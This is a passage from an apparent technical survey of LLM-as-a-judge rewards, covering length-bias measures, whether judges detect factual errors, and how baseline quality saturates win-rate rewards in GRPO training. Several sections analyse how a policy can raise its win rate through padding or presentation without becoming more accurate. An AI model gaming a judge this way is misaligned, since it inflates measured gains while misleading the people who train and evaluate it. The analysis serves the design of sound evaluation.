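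Two studies of unedited pairs reached very different results. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four models summarise 200 science articles from the *Guardian*. Their four judges included GPT-OSS-120B, the model Wang and colleagues used. The longer summary won about 74% of the decided comparisons, although winners were only 13 to 14 words longer than losers on average. The models then rewrote their summaries until each was about a tenth as long as its article. This shrank the average gap to about one word, and the longer summary won 57% of the time.

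They read this as evidence of a length bias that equal lengths mostly remove. But the first result could also have another explanation. If one model's summaries were both better and longer, a judge that assessed only quality would also choose the longer ones. Making the lengths equal limits the influence of length but does not show why the longer summaries had been winning.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on 2,391 pairs from MT-Bench, a set of chat answers with human preference votes. Each judge saw every pair in both orders. The measure was:

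length preference = correlation between (length of A − length of B) and the verdict

All 21 correlations between the length difference and the verdict were below 0.011, including 0.0024 for GPT-OSS-120B, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means that the length difference predicts the verdict perfectly. Norman and colleagues conclude that verbosity bias has become much smaller since 2023, but caution that they tried only one prompt and one measure.

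These correlations are surprisingly low. With 2,391 pairs, chance typically produces a correlation of about 0.02 in either direction, yet the largest value was half that. Because the judges often agree with each other, a single unusual sample could explain some of this. But if better answers tend to be longer, even a fair judge should show a clear positive correlation. Hu and colleagues found that preferred answers were generally longer than rejected ones in 14 widely used preference datasets.

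The length effects in the two answer orders could have cancelled out. Suppose a judge always prefers a 300-word answer to a 100-word one. When the long answer comes first, the length difference (first minus second) is +200 and the judge picks the first answer. After the swap, the difference is −200 and the judge picks the second, so length predicts the verdict perfectly. But if the analysis keeps +200 for both orders, the opposite verdicts average out and the correlation is zero. Norman and colleagues do not specify in their definition how to combine the orders, so this is only a possibility, but it is a good reason not to treat their result as strong evidence that length no longer matters.

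### How the measures can conflict

Even without calculation errors, two measures can give opposite results for the same judge. A further measure, from *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026), takes account of which answer is better:

length bias = accuracy when the better answer is longer − accuracy when the better answer is shorter

A hypothetical judge compares six pairs of answers and picks the better one every time. In four pairs, the better answer is 20 words longer. In the other two, it is 400 words shorter because the worse answer is padded.

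| Pair | Words in A | Words in B | A − B | Better answer, which wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 220 | 200 | +20 | A |
| 2 | 200 | 220 | −20 | B |
| 3 | 220 | 200 | +20 | A |
| 4 | 200 | 220 | −20 | B |
| 5 | 600 | 200 | +400 | B |
| 6 | 200 | 600 | −400 | A |

With a win for A coded as +1 and a win for B as −1, the three measures are:

| Measure | Result | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Share for the longer answer − share for the shorter | 4/6 − 2/6 = +0.33 | The judge favours long answers |
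| Correlation of length difference and verdict | −0.52 | The judge favours short answers |
| Accuracy when the better answer is longer − accuracy when it is shorter | 100% − 100% = 0 | The judge has no length bias |

The difference in shares weights every pair equally, while the two bloated answers dominate the correlation. Only the difference in accuracy separates length from quality, but calculating it requires knowing which answer in each pair is better.

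A judge without length bias can still change the length of a policy's answers. If the answers in a group differ by about 20 words and the longer ones are usually better, the judge will reward the longer ones and the policy will start writing more. The penalty for bloat will have no effect until some answers become bloated. Checking whether the longer answers within each group win more often is therefore a better way to predict whether training will lengthen or shorten answers than measuring bias on a separate benchmark.

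### What a policy would learn

The padding and truncation tests can together distinguish several kinds of judge, each of which would teach a policy something different.

| What the judge favours | Original or padded copy | Complete or truncated copy | What the policy learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Padded | Complete | To pad |
| Brevity | Original | Truncated | To cut, including useful facts |
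| Information | Tie | Complete | To add content |
| Information without filler | Original | Complete | To add content and cut filler |
| Absence of errors | Tie | Tie, unless the cut removes an error | To drop doubtful claims |

If the judge favours length, the policy can win more comparisons by adding padding such as "There are many aspects to consider here", and its answers will get longer without becoming more detailed. Padding is especially effective when the reward also includes an accuracy check, because it contains no claims that could fail the check.

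Hu and colleagues measured a similar effect in models trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers rather than with a live judge. The average answer from a 7-billion-parameter model grew from 204 to 283 words, and the model's win rate rose by 4.7 percentage points. When its answers were compared with baseline responses of similar length, the gain was 3.2 points. The training had improved the answers, but their extra length inflated the measured gain.

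Training with a judge that penalizes filler also shortens answers, but only until the filler is gone, and the number of claims need not change. A judge that rewarded brevity itself would keep favoring cuts after that point, and the policy would start to drop facts. None of these studies found such a judge. GPT-4 rejected most of the concise answers in Hu and colleagues' experiment, and all of Soumik's judges usually chose the complete answer over the truncated one.

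Recent strong judges seem closest to favouring information without filler. This conclusion is tentative because the clearest evidence on padding comes from the 2026 models, while that on truncation comes from older ones. Smaller judges are more likely to reward length itself, as Llama 3 8B did with repeated text.

A preference for accurate answers can easily look like a preference for short ones, because every extra claim risks an error. A judge that detected every error and considered nothing else would often choose the shorter answer. But it would not reward cutting claims that are certainly true or favor the shorter of two error-free answers.

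A general preference for shorter answers is unlikely to explain Wang and colleagues' result, since GPT-OSS-120B favoured the longer summaries in Zarei and colleagues' study. But Zarei and colleagues asked it to judge overall quality, not density.

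## Whether judges reward accuracy

Wang and colleagues' explanation, that the judge prefers accurate answers, holds only if the judge notices false claims. Whether it does depends largely on what it can check them against.

### What a judge can check

A judge working from memory is given only the question and the two answers. It can catch arithmetic slips, contradictory sentences, and false statements about famous subjects, but it will rarely catch a wrong birth year for a minor politician, because the wrong year looks as plausible as the right one.

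*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) tested LLM judges on difficult questions with known answers. GPT-4o answered each question several times, and the benchmark kept 350 pairs in which one answer was correct and the other wasn't. Because the same model wrote both answers, their style gave little indication of which was correct. As a judge, GPT-4o chose the correct answer in 56.6% of pairs, and it solved 54.6% of the same questions correctly itself. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64.3% as a judge and 64.6% as a solver. A judge's ability to recognise a correct answer seems to depend heavily on whether it could find that answer itself.

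These scores are better than they look, because random guessing would score 25%, not 50%. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and a verdict that changed with the order counted as a failure.

Extra thinking helps with some errors much more than others. Tan and colleagues ran OpenAI's o3-mini as a judge at three levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Knowledge | Logic puzzles and similar | Maths | Coding |
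|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 63.0% | 69.4% | 83.9% | 83.3% |
| Medium | 62.3% | 86.7% | 85.7% | 92.9% |
| High | 67.5% | 89.8% | 87.5% | 100% |

A judge can reason its way to the solution of a puzzle but not to a date it never learned. The knowledge questions come from college-level exams and include physics, where reasoning helps, so the gap could be wider for purely factual questions, such as those about people's lives.

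Wang and colleagues' claim checker had the documents behind each question, so it could test even obscure claims without relying on memory. But documents are incomplete. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) reports a test on 26 short answers that human annotators considered correct but that didn't match the reference answers. Judges with only the references gave them average scores of 0.29 to 0.34, while judges with facts retrieved for the purpose gave 0.65 to 0.78. In a set of 624 answers, a judge relying on references wrongly accepted 5 and wrongly rejected 66.

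A judge with web search can look up claims that no supplied document covers, but searching is expensive. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) estimated that using Gemini 2.5 Pro to grade 32,768 samples per step for 300 training steps would cost about $344,000 in search fees alone. Wang and colleagues used Gemini with search to evaluate their trained models, but not to train them.

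| What the judge has | What it can check | What it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Memory only | Logic, arithmetic, contradictions, well-known facts | Plausible errors about obscure subjects |
| Source documents | Whether the documents support each claim | True claims that the documents omit, and errors in the documents |
| Web search | Most claims that someone has written about online | Claims it doesn't look up |

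### Less accurate answers that won

Chen and colleagues, who designed the three-part reward described earlier, checked several models' answers claim by claim and also had GPT-4o compare the answers in pairs. They gave GPT-4o a prompt from the AlpacaEval benchmark, and it judged the answers without looking anything up.

QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 are reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. The table compares each with a similar model that doesn't reason first. The last two rows compare trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B with the original. Chen and colleagues trained the first version to imitate the most precise of ten answers to each question. They made the second by training the first further with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The figures are averages over six sets of fact-seeking questions.

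| Model | Compared with | Factual precision | Supported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | Qwen 2.5 32B | 38.3% against 51.4% | 27.3 against 21.9 | 68.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-V3 | 44.7% against 55.0% | 27.0 against 30.7 | 55.0% |
| Llama 8B, imitation | Llama 8B | 55.9% against 45.0% | 17.5 against 23.5 | 51.0% |
| Llama 8B, imitation and DPO | Llama 8B | 67.8% against 45.0% | 25.7 against 23.5 | 37.8% |

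Across the four comparisons, the more a model gained in precision over its counterpart, the less often it won. Greater accuracy wasn't enough to win, but four comparisons are too few to show that errors made GPT-4o more likely to choose an answer, and the answers differed in many other ways.

QwQ could have won partly because its answers were more detailed, with about five more supported claims each. But on the Factory-Hard set, it still won 75.7% of the time, even though it gave about as many supported claims per answer as its counterpart (8.8 against 8.9) and had lower precision (13.9% against 22.6%).

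DeepSeek-R1's wins are harder to explain by detail. On all six sets, it had lower precision and fewer supported claims than DeepSeek-V3 but won more than half of the comparisons. Its win rate was highest on biographies, at 60.3%, although it gave 19 supported claims per biography and V3 gave 24. Dividing supported claims by precision suggests that both models made about 60 claims per biography, so R1 would have had no advantage in detail even if GPT-4o had mistaken false claims for useful information. The remaining possible explanations are qualities that claim checking doesn't measure, such as clearer organisation, more appealing formatting or a better fit to the question.

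Relevance probably matters most for the DPO model. On Factory-Hard, training raised its precision from 22.2% to 50.9% and its supported claims from 7.8 to 16.4, yet it won only 30.1% of comparisons with the original model. Chen and colleagues had chosen training pairs with the largest difference in precision between answers of similar length. They didn't select for answers that addressed the question, and some of their other models learned to add true but marginal facts. If the DPO model did the same, GPT-4o may have been right to reject its answers.

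The imitation model comes closest to the situation in Wang and colleagues' hypothesis, because its answers contained fewer claims but were more accurate. On LongFact, its precision rose from 60.0% to 75.1% while its supported claims fell from 36.8 to 26.2, and it won 55.7% of comparisons. On AlpacaFact, a set of factual requests from ordinary users, its precision rose from 60.2% to 70.1% and its supported claims fell from 30.7 to 22.9, but it won only 43.1% of comparisons.

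These results don't show whether GPT-4o failed to detect the errors or detected them but gave more weight to something else. The AlpacaEval prompt is about how well an answer follows the instructions, so a judge could comply with it fully without checking any facts.

### A judge that could search the web

Prasad and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B to hallucinate less, using a judge that was set up to check facts and able to do so. The reward came from probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. Their best result, a 58% reduction in hallucinations, depends on a system that flags doubtful claims as the model writes and inserts corrections into the text. Without that system, the trained model's answers had about 10% fewer false claims than the original model's.

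The preference test used these plain answers, with no corrections inserted. For each of 999 questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro compared one answer from the original model with one from the trained model, shown in random order. It could search the web and had instructions to consider factual accuracy, completeness, clarity and specificity. It preferred the trained model's answer 508 times (50.9%) and the original model's 491 times.

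Prasad and colleagues wanted to know whether training had damaged the answers in some other way, and a nearly even split was reassuring. The comparison is a rather weak test of whether judges reward accuracy, because the two models differed little in accuracy. Both made about 63 claims per answer, and roughly 17.5 of the original model's claims were false, compared with 15.8 of the trained model's.

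The average error counts are so close that, by chance, the trained model's answer would often contain more errors than the original's. If errors occurred independently, a judge that counted them all correctly and considered nothing else would prefer the trained model about 64% of the time, or less if errors came in clusters. The actual rate of 50.9% is well below 64%, given a margin of error of about 3 percentage points for 999 comparisons. Accuracy therefore had much less influence than it would have had on such a judge, but a modest preference for it could have gone undetected.

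Gemini had also measured the 10% difference, by extracting the claims from each answer and verifying them with web search. The same model with the same tool found the errors when it checked claims individually, but showed almost no preference when it compared whole answers. In the comparison, its output was limited to 16,384 tokens, or about 130 for each of the roughly 126 claims in a pair, so it could hardly have checked every claim thoroughly.

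Prasad and colleagues also tested a weaker judge, Gemma, which did worse. It graded its own corrections from 1 to 10, without search. When Gemma generated a single response to each detected error, 17% of the responses corrected or withdrew the claim. Choosing among 256 responses using Gemma's grades raised this to 22%, while choosing with the probes raised it to 34%. The model therefore contained information about accuracy that its grades mostly didn't reflect. In an earlier version of the project, training against Gemma's grades made the policy hallucinate more. Prasad and colleagues give few details of that run, and it used scores rather than comparisons, but it shows that a reward intended to improve accuracy can reduce it when the judge can't recognise errors.

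### Where correctness decides the verdict

The evidence is much more favourable to judges when each answer is either right or wrong. *Correct Looks Better* (Remeli and Hardt, 2026) turned five benchmarks into questions without answer options, collected answers from 10 to 27 models per benchmark, and asked judges which of two answers they were more confident was correct. It then ranked the models by their wins and compared this ranking with one based on accuracy.

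With GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller relative of the judge Wang and colleagues used, the two rankings differed on only 6% to 9% of model pairs on four benchmarks. On SimpleQA, which asks short factual questions, they differed on 20%. A random ranking would differ on about 50%, so 20% is still a good result for a judge that could answer only 4.9% of those questions itself. When the judge graded each answer alone instead of comparing two, the figure rose to 38%.

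The judge favored the better models' answers for more than their correctness. In about 58% of comparisons, both answers were right or both were wrong, and a ranking based only on those comparisons still put most of the models in the right order.

Remeli and Hardt identified one such cue, which they call echo. It occurs when a model fails to stop after its final answer and repeats itself. They added repeated text to one answer in each of 500 pairs and had OpenAI's o3 judge the pairs. When the two answers were equally right or wrong, o3 chose the first answer 29% of the time if it contained the repetition and 81% of the time if the second one did. When only one answer was correct, the difference shrank to 7 points, which could be chance. So o3 relied on correctness unless the answers were equally right or wrong, in which case it relied on presentation.

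This supports using judges to rank models more than using them to train models. Among the models tested, those that repeated themselves also tended to be less accurate, so penalizing repetition helped the judge rank them correctly. But a policy in training can win more often by no longer repeating itself, without becoming more accurate. Remeli and Hardt did not test models trained to win comparisons.

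Suppose a policy and the baseline it is compared with are each correct 60% of the time, and the judge picks the correct answer in 70% of the pairs where only one is correct. If the policy's accuracy improves to 70%, its win rate rises from 50% to 52%. If its accuracy instead stays at 60%, but a change in presentation raises its chance of winning from 50% to 65% when the answers are both right or both wrong, its win rate rises to about 58%, because such pairs make up 52% of the total. The change in presentation raises the win rate about four times as much as the gain in accuracy, and is probably easier to learn.

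Judges' random mistakes, unlike consistent ones, tend to cancel out over thousands of training comparisons, so the policy can learn something from even a 2-point gain. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* makes a similar point about grading, that the number of errors matters less than whether they are consistently in the same direction.

### Newer judges

Judges have also become much better at recognising correct answers. Norman and colleagues also ran their 21 judges on Tan and colleagues' 350 pairs and reported Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

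kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If chance agreement is 50%, a judge that is right 80% of the time has a kappa of (0.8 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. The table also shows kappa on MT-Bench, where the correct label is the response that human raters preferred.

| Judge | Released | Correct answer chosen on JudgeBench | Kappa on JudgeBench | Kappa on MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
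| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 66.7% | 0.309 | 0.451 |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 75.1% | 0.487 | 0.451 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | August 2025 | 85.4% | 0.687 | 0.441 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 95.6% | 0.875 | 0.489 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 81.2% | 0.606 | 0.457 |

A judge's agreement with human preferences is a poor guide to whether it can identify correct answers. Kappa nearly doubled from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4 on JudgeBench, which tests correctness, but hardly changed on MT-Bench, which tests agreement with human preferences. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench.

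Some of these figures need adjusting before they can be compared. GPT-4o wrote all the answers in JudgeBench, which may make the pairs unusually hard for it to judge. When Tan and colleagues built a second set from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, that model's accuracy as a judge fell from 64.3% to 44.8%. Norman and colleagues may have lowered GPT-5.4's score by turning off its reasoning. They also counted one verdict per pair instead of requiring the same verdict in both answer orders, which helps explain why GPT-4o scored 10 points higher than in Tan and colleagues' test.

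This evidence is not enough to overturn the trend. Chen and colleagues' judge, GPT-4o, was among the weakest of the 21, and a stronger one might have rated QwQ's answers less favorably. Nobody seems to have repeated their comparison with a stronger judge.

### One right answer and many small claims

A judge that reliably picks the correct solution to a maths problem may still be poor at comparing the accuracy of two biographies. In a JudgeBench pair, one answer is right and the other is wrong, so a judge can choose correctly by finding a single decisive mistake. When two long factual answers are compared, both usually contain errors. Before training, only 1% of biographies from Wang and colleagues' MiMo model were fully correct, so in about 98% of pairs both biographies would contain an error. These pairs resemble the ones in which Remeli and Hardt's judges relied on presentation.

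A judge comparing long answers also has to check many claims. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) reports that a language model assessing individual facts from long answers was right 94% of the time. If its mistakes were independent, it would assess every claim in a 20-claim answer correctly only 29% of the time. A judge comparing two such answers has 40 claims to assess, and nothing requires it to examine each one.

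The judge then has to weigh errors against detail. An answer with 20 correct claims and two errors is less precise than one with eight correct claims and no errors, but many readers would find the first more useful. Unless the judge's instructions specify how to make this trade-off, there is no correct verdict.

Missed errors make this worse, because a false claim that the judge doesn't catch looks like additional information. Take the average numbers of claims in MiMo's answers before and after training with Wang and colleagues' main recipe. On LongFact, the earlier model made 23.3 claims, about 3.6 of them false, and the trained one made 15.9, about 1.4 of them false. A judge that caught half of the false claims would see one more error in the longer answer, but also about six more claims that looked correct. For the shorter answer to win, each visible error would have to count as much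 as about six apparently correct claims. The same calculation for other cases gives:

| Share of false claims the judge catches | LongFact | Biographies |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.4 | 0.1 |
| 50% | 5.8 | 1.2 |
| 10% | 33 | 9.9 |

Each figure is the number of apparently correct claims that one visible error must outweigh before the judge prefers the trained model's answer. The calculation assumes that the judge values the total amount of information and never mistakes a true claim for a false one.

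Biographies require much less weight on accuracy than LongFact does because most of the claims in the earlier model's biographies were false. If a judge can detect the errors, almost any weight on accuracy is enough to favour the shorter biography. But a judge that can't look up facts is most likely to miss errors in biographical details.

### How far judges prefer accurate answers

A capable judge usually prefers a correct answer to an incorrect one when it can tell which is correct. When long answers differ in their share of false claims, the studies above show at most a weak preference for the more accurate answer, and a difference in style, relevance or detail can easily override it.

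Wang and colleagues' hypothesis requires the stronger version, and its plausibility depends on what information their win-rate judge had access to. The judge, GPT-OSS-120B, is reasonably capable, choosing the correct answer in 85% of JudgeBench pairs. Where the question included a web document, it could compare both answers with the text and catch many of the errors. For the other questions, Wang and colleagues do not specify whether the judge had the claim checker's source documents. Without them, it would have had to recognise false statements about obscure subjects unaided.

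## How the quality of the baseline response changes the reward

Even if Wang and colleagues' judge recognised every error, its verdicts might not have rewarded detail, because a win also depends on the baseline response. Nearly any answer beats a very poor baseline response, and hardly any beats an excellent one.

### The Bradley-Terry model

The Bradley-Terry model is the usual way to describe how the chance of a win depends on quality. It assigns each answer a quality score and assumes that only the difference between the two scores matters:

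chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

This is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that is steep in the middle and flat at both ends.

| Lead over the baseline response | Chance of winning | Increase from one more point |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 23.1 percentage points |
| 1 | 73.1% | 15.0 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 7.2 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 2.9 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.4 |

The curve is symmetric, so an answer that trails by 5 points wins 0.7% of the time. Adding the same number to both scores doesn't change the win rate. A one-point lead is the difference in quality that wins 73% of the time, so the same difference in quality equals fewer points when the judge is more erratic.

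*Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) points out that a trainer can measure a win rate without the model, by counting wins. The model is useful here because it predicts how the win rate will change when the baseline response changes.

### How often the verdicts are unanimous

If an answer beats the baseline with probability p, a reward of 1 or 0 has a variance of p(1 − p). The variance peaks at 0.25 when p is 0.5 and shrinks towards zero as p approaches 0 or 1. The slope of the logistic curve is also p(1 − p), so a small improvement of d in log-odds raises the chance of winning by about d × p(1 − p). The same improvement therefore adds little to the expected reward when the answer almost always wins or almost always loses.

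If each answer in a group of eight has the same chance p of winning, the verdicts are unanimous with probability p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸, and a unanimous group provides no signal.

| Chance of a win | Variance | Unanimous groups of 8 | Unanimous groups of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.8% | 0.003% |
| 70% | 0.21 | 5.8% | 0.3% |
| 90% | 0.09 | 43% | 19% |
| 95% | 0.05 | 66% | 44% |
| 99% | 0.01 | 92% | 85% |

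The figures for 10%, 5% and 1% mirror those for 90%, 95% and 99%. Dynamic sampling can replace unanimous groups, but at a 99% win rate it needs about 13 groups of eight, or roughly 100 judge calls, to find one with mixed results.

The average win rate over all questions can hide most of this. If the policy wins 99% of the time on half the questions and 1% on the other half, its average is 50%, but 92% of groups are unanimous. Something similar happens in real training. *Sharpen Without Search* (2026) reports that all sixteen answers received the same reward in 234 of 600 groups (39%) on maths questions. If every answer had had the average chance of success, fewer than 2% of groups would have been unanimous.

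Bay and Yearick applied the formula to 215,608 maths problems, using the share of 64 attempts in which Llama 3.1 8B solved each one. They calculated that 44% of groups of eight and 17% of groups of 64 would be unanimous. Larger groups can't eliminate the problem, because the model solved 7.2% of the problems in all 64 attempts and 4.0% in none.

Training can change these proportions. In Bay and Yearick's simulation of 6,000 questions, the share of unanimous groups rose towards 100% as the success rates improved. The same should happen with a win-rate reward if the policy keeps improving and the baseline response stays fixed.

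Hard questions can also become more useful for training as the policy improves. *Where Groups Split* (Ellison, Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical question whose success rate rises from 55% to 92% during training, and a harder one whose rate rises from 5% to 20%. In groups of eight answers, the share of groups that are all right or all wrong rises from 1% to 51% for the easier question and falls from 66% to 17% for the harder one. A baseline response that suits the policy at the start may therefore be too easy to beat later, while one that looks too strong at first may become useful.

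Ellison and colleagues used a short trial run to predict which maths questions would produce mixed groups, then sampled those more often. For a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the share of mixed groups rose from 45.8% to 60.7% and accuracy from 37.7% to 39.5%. The gain is modest, but it suggests that unanimous groups make training less effective.

### What dividing by the standard deviation changes

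GRPO's division by the standard deviation partly compensates for the falling variance. In a large group with a 90% win rate, the mean is 0.9 and the standard deviation is √0.09 = 0.3. The advantages are:

- for a win, (1 − 0.9) ÷ 0.3 = +0.33
- for a loss, (0 − 0.9) ÷ 0.3 = −3

At a 90% win rate, the advantages would be +0.1 for a win and −0.9 for a loss if GRPO didn't divide by the group's standard deviation. A group of eight can't have a win rate of exactly 90%, but with seven wins and one loss, the GRPO advantages are +0.38 for each win and −2.65 for the loss. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that omitting the division shrinks the advantages in such a group by about a factor of three.

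However, the division does not make a rare loss more informative. If two styles of answer differ slightly in quality, their chances of winning differ by an amount proportional to p(1 − p), while the standard deviation of a single verdict is √(p(1 − p)). Dividing both by the same number leaves their ratio unchanged, so a trainer still needs about 2.8 times as many verdicts to tell the two styles apart at a 90% win rate as at 50%, and about 25 times as many at 99%.

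Dividing by the group's standard deviation also magnifies the judge's mistakes. Suppose all eight answers deserve to win, but the judge gets 5% of its verdicts wrong. In 34% of groups, at least one answer will lose by mistake. If exactly one does, GRPO gives it an advantage of −2.65, and the policy learns to avoid whatever that answer contained.

In *ArenaRL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) warn about this effect for judges that score answers individually. In an example from their training, a judge's repeated scores for the same answer varied about as much as its scores for different answers. When such scores are close together, dividing by their small standard deviation turns random variation into large advantages.

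### One judge and three baseline responses

An invented example shows how the baseline response determines whether the reward favours detail. A judge gives an answer one point for each correct claim and subtracts three for each wrong one, and its verdicts follow the Bradley-Terry model. The policy writes either a short answer with 8 correct claims and no errors, which scores 8, or a detailed answer with 13 correct claims and one error, which scores 10.

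| Baseline response | Correct claims | Wrong claims | Score | Short answer wins | Detailed answer wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-filled | 20 | 8 | −4 | Nearly always | Nearly always |
| Good | 12 | 1 | 9 | 27% | 73% |
| Excellent | 30 | 0 | 30 | Almost never | Almost never |

In a group with four short answers and four detailed ones, typically one short answer and three detailed ones beat the good baseline response. Since half the answers win, GRPO gives each win an advantage of +1 and each loss −1. The detailed answers average +0.5 and the short ones −0.5, so the policy learns to write more detailed answers.

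All eight answers beat the error-filled baseline response in all but about one group in 36,000. Groups with even one win against the excellent baseline are rarer still. The judge's preference for the extra detail is just as strong in these cases, but it has almost no effect on the policy's reward.

The detailed answer is more likely to win in all three rows, even where the difference is too small to matter. Under the Bradley-Terry model, changing the baseline response can make a judge's preference between two answers hard to detect from their win rates, but it can't reverse which answer has the higher win rate.

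When the baseline response is about as good as the policy's answers, the reward is more sensitive to the judge's bad preferences as well as its good ones. If the judge took away six points for each error, the detailed answer would score 7 and the good baseline response 6. The short answer would win 88% of the time and the detailed one 73%, so the policy would learn to write less. Similarly, if the judge favors padding, the policy learns padding fastest when the baseline is this close in quality.

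How quickly the reward saturates also depends on how consistent the judge is. Suppose the original judge were less consistent, so that an answer needed a lead of five points, instead of one, to win 73% of the time. The short and detailed answers would then beat the error-filled baseline response 92% and 94% of the time, so more groups would contain both wins and losses. But against the good baseline response, the two answers would win 45% and 55% of the time, which is a smaller gap than with the original judge.

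### When the win is part of a larger reward

When the win term in a combined reward like Wang and colleagues' is saturated, only the accuracy reward shapes the answers. If the reward is factual precision plus 0.2 for a win, the short invented answer then scores higher than the detailed one, because its precision is 1 and the detailed answer's is 13 ÷ 14, or about 0.93.

| Baseline response | Average reward, short answer | Average reward, detailed answer | Which is ahead |
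|---|---|---|---|
| Error-filled | 1.20 | 1.13 | Short, by 0.07 |
| Good | 1.05 | 1.07 | Detailed, by 0.02 |
| Excellent | 1.00 | 0.93 | Short, by 0.07 |

Here the choice of baseline response reverses the direction of training, even though the judge's preferences stay the same. When the win term is saturated, the answers' rewards differ only through precision, and the short one scores higher on it.

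Under Wang and colleagues' all-or-nothing accuracy rule, however, the detailed answer would earn less than the short one even with the good baseline response. With a win worth 0.2, the detailed answer gains an average of only 0.09 over the short one but loses a full point for its single error.

Saturation is less of a problem if the win term is only meant to prevent harm, which is why Chen and colleagues rewarded wins over the original model's answer. Such a safeguard still works if it has no influence while all the answers are acceptable, as long as worse answers start to lose. An incentive to add detail, however, has to distinguish between acceptable answers.

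Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, point out that a reward term that averages close to its maximum can still affect training if it varies within groups. Suppose four of the eight answers in a group pass an accuracy test and seven beat the baseline response, with a pass and a win worth the same. The variance is 0.25 for accuracy and 0.11 for winning. If accuracy and winning are unrelated, the win term accounts for about 30% of the variance in the total reward. Some training methods standardise each term separately before adding them, which would raise the win term's share to half.

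Their remedy is to reduce a term's weight as its average approaches the maximum. On maths problems, this improved correctness in 12 of 15 comparisons with a method that standardises the terms but keeps their weights fixed. Reducing the weight makes sense for a goal such as correct formatting, where a high average means that the policy has learned the task. But a 95% win rate may only mean that the baseline responses are poor. Reducing the weight would then remove what little incentive for detail was left.

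### Evidence from ranking models

Benchmark designers make a similar choice when they pick a fixed comparison model and rank other models by how often they beat it. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this choice matters. Five judges compared every pair of 22 models on the 750 requests in Arena-Hard-v2.0, a benchmark of difficult user questions and creative writing tasks, which produced about 900,000 judgments.

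They then ranked the models again once for each of the 22 models, using only the comparisons with that model. They measured the agreement between two rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if the rankings put every pair of models in the same order and −1 if they put every pair in opposite orders. The table gives four of the results with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge.

| Comparison model | Agreement with the ranking from all pairs | Pairs in the wrong order, of 231 | Agreement with human ranking | Informative verdicts |
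|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.957 | 5 | 0.514 | 57.8% |
| o3 Mini | 0.948 | 6 | 0.486 | 61.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.827 | 20 | 0.448 | 50.9% |
| o3 | 0.818 | 21 | 0.324 | 45.5% |

The strongest model, o3, was the worst baseline. It beat all the others on about 500 of the 750 requests, so those comparisons couldn't help to rank the others. Llama 4 Maverick, one of the weakest models, was nearly as bad, and models from the middle of the ranking were the best baselines.

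The last column shows how often two models received different verdicts on the same request. A training group similarly needs answers that receive different verdicts. If two answers each win independently with probability p, their verdicts differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is twice the variance of the reward. The shares in the table can exceed 50% partly because the judges used five levels, from a clear loss to a clear win.

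The choice of baseline mattered even more when the judge was GPT-OSS-120B, which Wang and colleagues used. Agreement with the full ranking ranged from 0.948 down to 0.662 for o3, although a summary table in the same paper gives a narrower range of 0.957 to 0.766.

The Arena-Hard test had no very weak comparison model, but a smaller test on AlpacaEval did. Comparing against Falcon 40B, an old open model, put 11 of 55 pairs in the wrong order, while comparing against Mixtral 8x22B put only one in the wrong order. This is the closest parallel to an error-filled baseline response, and it supports the prediction that comparisons with a very easy opponent provide little information.

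Uninformative verdicts also increase the number of comparisons needed. Suppose one model does better than another in 55% of the cases where their verdicts differ. Don-Yehiya and colleagues calculate that a benchmark needs 617 informative requests to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference. The total needed is 1,012 requests with the most informative comparison model and 1,372 with o3, but Arena-Hard has only 750 requests. If the better model leads in 60% of those cases, the totals fall to 251 and 341.

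A poor choice of comparison model lowered agreement with the human ranking at least as much as a poor choice of judge did. Agreement differed by 0.181 between the best and worst judges, and by 0.181 to 0.305 between the best and worst comparison models, depending on the judge.

Saturation explains only part of this, since the share of informative verdicts accounted for about 59% of the variation in agreement with the full ranking. Qwen3 235B had almost the same share of informative verdicts as Gemma 3 27B, at 57.6%, but its agreement was only 0.844. Some comparison models seem to distort the ranking in other ways.

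### Judges whose preferences go in circles

Non-transitive preferences may distort the reward. A judge is transitive if, whenever it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C. The Bradley-Terry model assumes transitivity because it gives each answer one fixed score. Real judges sometimes prefer C to A, as in rock-paper-scissors.

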